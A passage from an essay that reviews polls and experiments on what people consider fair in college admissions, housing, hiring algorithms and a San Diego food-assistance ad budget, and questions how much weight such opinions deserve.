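Asian Americans' answers vary in a similar way. The Manhattan Institute's *Stacking the Deck in Favor of Affirmative Action* describes a survey of Asian American voters in which 66% in 2016 and 64% in 2018 favoured programmes to help minorities and women "get better access to higher education". In 2023, only 37% of Asian adults told Pew they approved of colleges taking race and ethnicity into account, according to Hot Air's *Pew* (2023). Opinions may have changed in between, but the questions also differed, since the first described a benefit and the second described a selection method.

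What a question asks people to decide matters as well. Three polls published between May and July 2023, around the time the Supreme Court ended the use of race in college admissions, give very different impressions of public opinion:

- 63% said the Court should not stop colleges from considering race, in an AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune (2023).
- 33% wanted colleges to go on using race and 42% wanted them to stop, in a poll by UMass Amherst (2023).
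- 33% approved of selective colleges taking race into account and 50% disapproved, in the Pew poll quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats are out of touch with American opinion on affirmative action*.

People may object to a practice and still not want judges to forbid it, so neither of these results alone represents the public's view. In the AP-NORC poll, 68% also said that race should not be a significant factor in admissions, so at least 31% of respondents held that view but still wanted the Court to allow race to be considered.

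Survey questions come closest to describing equity when they give past discrimination as the reason for a preference. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, tested such wording in a national survey in November 2022 for *Americans for Meritocracy*. Researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of a question about race-based admissions, some of which included the phrase "because of past discrimination". On average across the versions, seven in ten people opposed the policy.

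The experiment also varied who would lose. The Manhattan Institute reports that 68% of Democrats supported affirmative action when the question named white students as the losers, but fewer than half did when it named Asian students. Since the policy and its beneficiaries stayed the same, these Democrats were also judging whether it was acceptable for a particular group to lose out. The 2020 housing case named white families as the losers, and support for equity might have been lower still if it had named a group that had itself faced discrimination.

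The order of questions can affect some people's answers and not others'. When Gallup varied whether it asked first about affirmative action for women or for racial minorities, only white men's answers changed. Some people apparently try to answer the second question the same way as the first.

Democrats and Republicans differ more over the word "equity" than over "equality". In YouGov's 2026 poll, 76% had a favourable opinion of "equality" and 64% of "equity". Among Democrats, 89% viewed "equality" favourably and 86% "equity", compared with 71% and 50% among Republicans. A questionnaire that used these words to label its options would now measure party loyalty along with opinions about what share each group should get.

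All of this evidence comes from the United States. Lima and colleagues note that recent court decisions there would probably make their affirmative algorithm illegal, and they think European law might be more permissive. People who live with different laws and different histories of discrimination may well answer differently.

### What an average hides

In the same poll, YouGov asked whether diversity, equity and inclusion programmes make things more or less fair. Employers and universities use these programmes to try to recruit and support under-represented groups. The last column below shows the answers scored from +2 (much more fair) to −2 (much less fair), leaving out people who weren't sure.

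| | Much more fair | Somewhat more | Neither | Somewhat less | Much less fair | Not sure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 18% | 23% | 16% | 7% | 22% | 13% | 0.1 |
| Democrats | 37% | 38% | 14% | 2% | 1% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Independents | 14% | 21% | 16% | 9% | 21% | 20% | 0.0 |
| Republicans | 6% | 13% | 18% | 11% | 43% | 9% | −0.8 |

Three quarters of Democrats said these programmes make things fairer, and over half of Republicans said they make things less fair. Only 16% of Americans said the programmes make no difference to fairness, although the overall average is close to that answer.

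Averages can hide disagreement even when the answers are split by party. Independents average almost exactly zero, but 35% of them answered "more fair" and 30% "less fair". To show such divisions, researchers have to publish how many people in each group gave each answer, and they should do so for every version of the scenario.

Views can also differ by race within a party. Overall, black Americans favour affirmative action more than white Americans do, but in the 2023 Pew results quoted by Hot Air, 59% of white Democrats approved of considering race in admissions, compared with about half of black Democrats. Similar shares of the two groups disapproved, and more black Democrats were unsure. This pattern would not be visible in a table that split respondents only by race or only by party. Researchers looking for such patterns need to recruit enough people in each combination of race and party,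 since a representative sample of 1,000 Americans includes only about 100 black adults of all parties.

Finally, a survey should report each group's ratings of every alternative. A table of liberals' average ratings for all four algorithms would have disproved the claim that liberals put affirmative algorithms on a par with equal treatment. Lima and colleagues have published their data and analysis scripts, so other researchers can produce that table.

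## How much should designers rely on answers about invented cases?

None of the 150 workers in the 2020 survey stood to gain or lose a loan, a house or a college place by their answers. People may choose differently when something is at stake, and better experiments can help address this problem. But a rule that most people sincerely consider fair may still be unfair, so an agency that wants to base an algorithm on such answers also needs an argument for why opinion should count.

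Self-driving cars are a well-known example of the first problem. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* cites research in which people approved of cars that do the least total harm but did not want to buy one themselves.

### Voting on your own bonus

To measure the difference directly, researchers have to ask people the same question with and without consequences. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) proposes such an experiment but contains no results. The researchers planned to give 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers an hour to copy out handwritten lines for a basic fee, with a possible bonus to follow. The workers would then choose between pairs of bonus schemes.

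Half of the participants would vote hypothetically. The other half would know that the researchers would pick one of their votes at random and carry it out, which gives them a reason to vote for the scheme they really prefer. Within each half, 250 people would learn the smallest, largest and average payment under each scheme, and 250 would not.

Peng and colleagues planned to use the uninformed workers to learn how real votes differ from hypothetical ones, and then check whether the same relationship predicts the informed workers' real votes. If it does, a cheap survey could replace an expensive vote. The abstract says the hypothetical votes won't affect anyone's pay, but the description of the groups says they will. This needs fixing because the comparison works only if those voters believe their votes don't count.

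A clear difference between the two halves would not show that hypothetical answers misstate what people think is fair, because workers may vote for whichever scheme pays them more. Suppose three workers share a $12 bonus after copying 60, 30 and 30 lines. Equal shares give each of them $4, and the contribution rule gives them $6, $3 and $3. If everyone votes for the larger payment, equal shares win two to one, whatever the three believe about fairness. Workers who don't know how their output compares with other people's can't easily tell which scheme would pay them more, so their votes should be more impartial.

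A third group that voted on strangers' bonuses would help separate fairness from self-interest. Andre's judges likewise divided other people's real earnings and had nothing to gain.

### Before and after the draw

People's answers can also depend on when researchers ask. *When Fair Isn’t Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) describes two equally deserving households and 20 lottery tickets, 10 red and 10 blue, one of which will win a cash prize. Household A already holds the red tickets but did nothing to earn them. Most people give all the blue tickets to household B, so that each household has a 50% chance of winning. When they then learn that the winning ticket is blue and may hand out the blue tickets again, most give five to each household.

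Each choice makes the chances equal at that moment, but together they favour A. A wins whenever the winning ticket is red, which happens half the time, and wins half of the other draws, for a total of 75%.

The first choice is a clear example of equity. A's earlier tickets count against it, so A gets none of the new tickets and B gets 10, which brings both totals to 10. Nobody has to guess why the earlier shares were unequal, and the new tickets are divided between the same two households. Yet the most common response is to switch to equality once the red tickets are worthless. People who do this seem to make up for an earlier share only while it still affects what the households will end up with.

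The same reasoning might explain some of the opposition to equity in the 2020 housing case. The 80 houses that went to white families in earlier years don't help the white families applying now, so a respondent who thinks this way would choose equal shares.

In the laboratory experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, the most common pattern was to equalise the chances before the draw and again afterwards, and people did not abandon it with experience. To find out whether people saw this switch as a weakness, the researchers let them commit to their first choice. About 40% strictly preferred to commit and about 30% preferred to stay flexible. But those most likely to switch were also more likely to want flexibility, and many of the others may have committed just to avoid answering twice.

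The researchers also asked people to write instructions before the draw. Many gave the households equal chances at the start but asked for an even split of the tickets if a blue one won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude to fairness is to follow a simple rule at each step, treating equal claimants equally, even if the steps add up to unequal chances.

People who support a housing lottery beforehand may want to adjust the result once they know who lost. A survey should therefore also include a question about what, if anything, the losers should get.

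### When the decision is about you

People rate an algorithm differently when it decides about them. For *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, researchers told Mechanical Turk workers that the platform was trying out an algorithm to award its "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker submitted an ID and learned whether they had passed. The researchers had actually assigned the results at random, which they explained at the end.

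Some workers read that the algorithm made mistakes in roughly 6% of cases for every group. Others read that it made mistakes for 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, with further gaps by age and race. Among the 579 workers in the analysis, failing lowered the average fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while reading about unequal errors lowered it by 0.40. Someone who passed under the biased algorithm would therefore typically rate it about 0.6 points fairer than someone who failed under the unbiased algorithm would rate that one.

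Self-interest may not explain all of this. Nearly three quarters of the workers had expected to pass, and a person who is sure of being qualified has reason to doubt an algorithm's accuracy after failing. But workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they did, even though the result matched their expectation. The 0.40 points may also reflect more than concern for others, since the bias benefited white workers. Their error rate was 0.7% in the biased version and 6.5% in the unbiased one.

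Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured behaviour as well as ratings in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*. They told 1,404 Mechanical Turk workers that an algorithm would decide who got a short paid job labelling pictures of dogs by breed, and that another person, the selector, had chosen it from three. Some workers saw accuracy figures that differed a little between the three algorithms, some saw figures that differed a lot, and the rest saw none.

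| | Information about the worker | Accuracy, small differences | Accuracy, large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | Performance on trial pictures | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| Algorithm 2 | The same, plus eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| Algorithm 3 | The same, plus parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The researchers again made the hiring decisions at random. They also recruited 114 selectors, who each compared two of the algorithms. Selectors tended to recommend the more accurate one, and they judged Algorithm 3 fairer than either of the others. Hired workers hardly distinguished between the algorithms. Rejected workers who saw accuracy figures were more satisfied and thought the decision better justified under Algorithms 2 and 3 than under Algorithm 1, but their fairness ratings did not differ significantly.

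At the end, each worker received $1 and could give some of it to the selector. Hired workers had rated the procedure fairer than rejected workers had, but the two groups were about equally likely to share. Rejected workers who had seen no accuracy figures rated the three algorithms much the same, but fewer of them shared when the algorithm had used their parents' occupation and income.

So ratings and behaviour each showed a difference that the other didn't. Sharing has the advantage of costing participants money. But people also share out of kindness or habit, and with only $1 at stake, the experiment can't show how they would react to losing a real job.

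A personal disadvantage could matter more to workers than the hiring decision. Workers with poor eyesight rated their experience about one point lower on a five-point scale than other workers did, a larger gap than the one between hired and rejected workers. Workers whose parents had low incomes gave almost the same ratings as other workers. An average over all workers would hide the lower ratings from those with poor eyesight.

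Respondents to an invented case usually have no such stake, so their answers are a poor forecast of how rejected applicants will react. Their answers may still be a better guide to what is fair than the applicants' reactions, because a personal stake can bias judgment. Judges stay out of cases in which they have an interest for the same reason.

### Food assistance in San Diego

Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues studied a real allocation in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (2023), though respondents had nothing obvious to gain from it. The researchers worked with GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food assistance and finds many of them through Google ads. In San Diego County, 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but Spanish speakers made only about 7% of the applications that came through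 the default ads. Finding a Spanish-speaking applicant costs more, so with a budget of about $400 a day, reaching more Spanish speakers means helping fewer people overall.

The researchers ran ads in both languages and calculated what different budgets would achieve. They tested two ways of bidding for ads, which gave a steeper and a milder trade-off. This is the steeper one:

| Budget for Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants per day | Spanish-speaking applicants per day | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
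|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

The third row follows from the researchers' assumption that results change in proportion to the budget. Koenecke and colleagues describe a move towards 23% as equity. Under the definitions used for algorithms, it is statistical parity, because it aims for the same rate of applications in both language groups and does not compensate for anything that happened before. The survey therefore tested how many applicants people would give up for equality between groups.

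The researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans through Prolific and kept the 1,532 who passed their checks. Of these, 626 saw one of the two real trade-offs, and the others saw invented ones in which Spanish speakers cost no more than English speakers. Everyone compared six budgets in all 15 possible pairs. After adjusting the sample to resemble the US population, the researchers estimated that 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred the budget with the most applicants under the steeper trade-off. The estimates were almost the same under the milder one.

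Koenecke and colleagues conclude that most people in every group they examined would accept fewer applicants for a better balance. But their method makes such a majority easy to reach, because it compares support for the most efficient budget with combined support for the other five. If a person clicked at random through all 15 pairs, the most efficient budget would come out as their favourite only about 27% of the time, even though the researchers broke ties in its favour. A direct comparison between that budget and the one closest to 23% is a stricter test. In that comparison, under the steeper trade-off, 37% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans chose the larger total.

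Even so, many respondents were willing to help fewer people in order to balance two groups. They were not following the simple rule of helping as many people as possible and otherwise giving equal shares, which fits all four majorities in the 2020 survey.

Another question in the same survey produced the opposite result. Respondents chose between helping one Spanish speaker and helping six English speakers, or three in the milder trade-off. Most people in both parties chose the English speakers. Koenecke and colleagues argue that this question can't measure what people want from a whole programme. Someone may want Spanish speakers to have a reasonable share of the places without wanting to add one more however many English speakers would miss out. Many respondents chose a budget in the middle, which fits this explanation.

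The two questions also involve different trade-offs. In the table, moving the whole budget to Spanish ads gains 10 Spanish speakers and loses 29 English speakers, or about three lost for each one gained. In the steeper version of the direct question, people were asked to give up six for each one gained. Someone could accept the first trade-off and reject the second without contradiction.

GetCalFresh later changed its advertising budget to bring the Spanish speakers' share close to 23%. The change most affected English speakers who no longer saw an ad and Spanish speakers who now did. The researchers lacked the resources to target food-assistance recipients or offer the survey in Spanish.

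### Should majority opinion count?

Even if a flawless survey found that 70% of the public, after careful thought, preferred to give each group the same number of houses, that would not settle whether an equal split is fair. Estornell and colleagues write that "what is popular need not be the same as what is right". *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* likewise presents its loan experiments as descriptive and states that it neither assumes nor shows that the views it found are desirable. It also opposes letting opinion polls alone decide which definition of fairness an algorithm should use.

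Designers still have a practical reason to ask people what they think is fair. Estornell and colleagues cite research on procedures such as arbitration, in which people complied more readily with a decision when they thought the procedure was fair. But this reason applies whether people's opinions are right or wrong. In a town where most people supported segregation, it would count in favour of segregated housing.

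One argument, based on legitimacy, is that when a public agency allocates houses, the people who pay for them and live with the results have a right to a say in the rules, even if they choose badly. That right is a good reason to hold elections and public hearings, where everyone can take part and object. It is a weak reason to rely on a paid survey, because nobody authorised a few hundred participants on Prolific to speak for the public.

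Public opinion might also be evidence of what is fair. Philosophers often use reflective equilibrium, a method of comparing general principles with judgements about particular cases and revising either until they fit. If nearly everyone judges that a family cheated out of a house should get the next one, that is a reason to doubt a principle that forbids it. *Reflective Equilibrium* defends using public opinion in this way, but only for judgements about cases. It argues that the public's judgements are better for this purpose than philosophers' because they have not been influenced by a commitment to principles.

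However, many people have political commitments, and a Democrat or a Republican who reads about houses and race may recognise a familiar dispute and take their party's usual side. Neutral cases, such as the one with the lottery tickets, avoid much of this problem, but they are further from the decisions agencies have to make.

Survey answers also need interpreting before they can serve as evidence. In *Public opinion and political philosophy* (1999), as summarised on PhilArchive, Adam Swift says that social scientists might benefit from philosophy partly because inconsistency is hard to identify. For example, the people who divided the lottery tickets twice contradicted themselves if fairness depends on each household's overall chance, but not if it means treating the households equally at each step. Researchers therefore need a theory of fairness to decide whether these people made a mistake.

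Counting everyone's opinion equally can also obscure the views of the people with the strongest claim. Suppose a group that officials treated unjustly makes up 10% of a sample, and 90% of its members favour compensation, compared with 30% of everyone else. Overall support is only 36%, and nearly all the opponents come from outside the wronged group. The group's members aren't neutral either, because they would benefit from compensation. Reporting each group's support separately lets readers see where the majority comes from, though it does not settle who is right.

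Some opinions depend on factual mistakes. A person may oppose compensation because they wrongly believe that officials always gave out houses by lottery. Their answer is then weak evidence of how they would respond to proven discrimination. An invented case has an advantage over an ordinary poll here, because the researcher can state what happened. Yet correcting a mistake doesn't always change the opinion. When Alesina and colleagues changed people's beliefs about the size of racial gaps, the participants' views on policy stayed the same.

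Respondents also tend to answer quickly. *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (Meier, 2023) concludes that the public generally judges such programmes intuitively, without making explicit trade-offs. Lindermayr and colleagues suggest that people judge an algorithm by their own often incomplete idea of how it works, and use rules of thumb when they lack the time or motivation to think further. Quick judgements can be right, as when most people immediately recognise that taking a bribe is unfair, but few would see at a glance that equal application rates in San Diego mean 12 fewer English speakers a day in return for four more Spanish speakers.

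### Do informed judgements deserve more weight?

As a compromise, designers could give more weight to answers from people who know the facts and have thought about them. The experiment with the "Master" qualification offers some support for this, because failing lowered fairness ratings least among workers with more than a bachelor's degree. But there were only 70 such workers, and giving educated people's answers extra weight would itself be unfair. It would be better to inform everyone who takes the survey.

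Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested a way of guiding people's thinking. In a Zurich laboratory, they asked 109 students with a background in science and technology to judge an employment agency that used predictions to decide who would get job coaching. The students chose one of four measures for comparing how the agency treated white and black job seekers.

About half of the students chose a measure directly from a list. The others answered two questions that guided them to one. The first was which outcomes benefit a job seeker, and the second was whether to compare everyone's benefits or only those of people who would find a job after coaching. The table's counts for students without guidance come from subtracting the number of guided students from the published totals.

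| Measure | White job seekers | Black job seekers | Chosen without guidance (54 students) | Chosen with guidance (55) | Expected from random answers to the two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 77% | 72% | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Received coaching | 88% | 67% | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Received coaching, among those it would help to a job | 78% | 69% | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| Received coaching and found a job | 69% | 46% | 4 | 10 | 9 |

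Guidance clearly changed the choices. Kandul and colleagues emphasise the increase for the last measure, which they consider closest to a comparison of benefits, and report that it is statistically significant. But a standard test comparing 4 of 54 students with 10 of 55 gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The third measure gained more, but the format could explain that. Three of the six pairs of answers led to it, so students answering at random would have ended up with it half the time. The guided students' choices were close to what random answers would produce, while the unguided students' choices were not. This makes it hard to argue that the guided choices were better informed.

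Guidance did not significantly change how fair the students considered the agency's decisions, but their ratings of the same decisions differed depending on which measure they had chosen. After calculating the figures, students who had chosen correct predictions, where the racial gap was 5 points, gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7. Those who had chosen the last measure, where the gap was 23 points, gave 2.5. The students picked their own measures, so other differences between them may have contributed. But an agency that wanted a good rating would have a reason to steer people towards the measure with the smallest gap, and Kandul and colleagues warn that such guidance could be used to manipulate people.

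Researchers could check for this by having a supporter and a critic of equity each write an accurate briefing, and giving each briefing to a random half of the respondents. If both halves change their minds in the same direction, the facts in the briefings probably caused the change. If each half moves towards the views of the person who wrote its briefing, surveys of "informed" opinion will give different results depending on who writes the briefing.

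### Letting people write the criteria

Researchers can also let people define fairness for themselves. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training how they would check a credit-rating system. Each participant first explained fairness in their own words, then learned about eight standard measures. With custom software and a researcher's help, they turned their ideas into criteria the researchers could test. Sessions lasted about 95 minutes.

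The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used a standard measure unchanged, eight combined several, and six were new measures of the system's results. The other 18 were rules about how the system should reach its decisions, and more than half of those listed information it should not use.

Many of these ideas differed from experts' usual choices. Researchers who work with this credit dataset typically protect people under 25 from age bias, but one participant also wanted to protect people over 65. Another was concerned about applicants with unskilled jobs. A third required that changing an applicant's gender never change the prediction, and that men and women receive good ratings equally often.

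Thirteen of the 18 participants tried to imagine how the system might treat other people unfairly. Five drew on their own disadvantages, including one who reported having been rejected before for being an immigrant. But the researchers had recruited everyone through a university's channels, and the sessions did not affect anyone's credit. The software also had no built-in way to refer to a group's success in earlier rounds of decisions, so a researcher would have had to program statistical equity for any participant who wanted it.

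The participants' criteria sometimes conflicted. One participant wanted the bank to leave gender out of the data, while another wanted it included but given no influence on the prediction. Luo and colleagues let each person decide how many of their own criteria the system had to satisfy, but participants worked in individual sessions, so they never had to settle their disagreements. A follow-up study could ask participants to agree on one set of criteria, then test whether those who conceded still accept the result when the system refuses them a loan.
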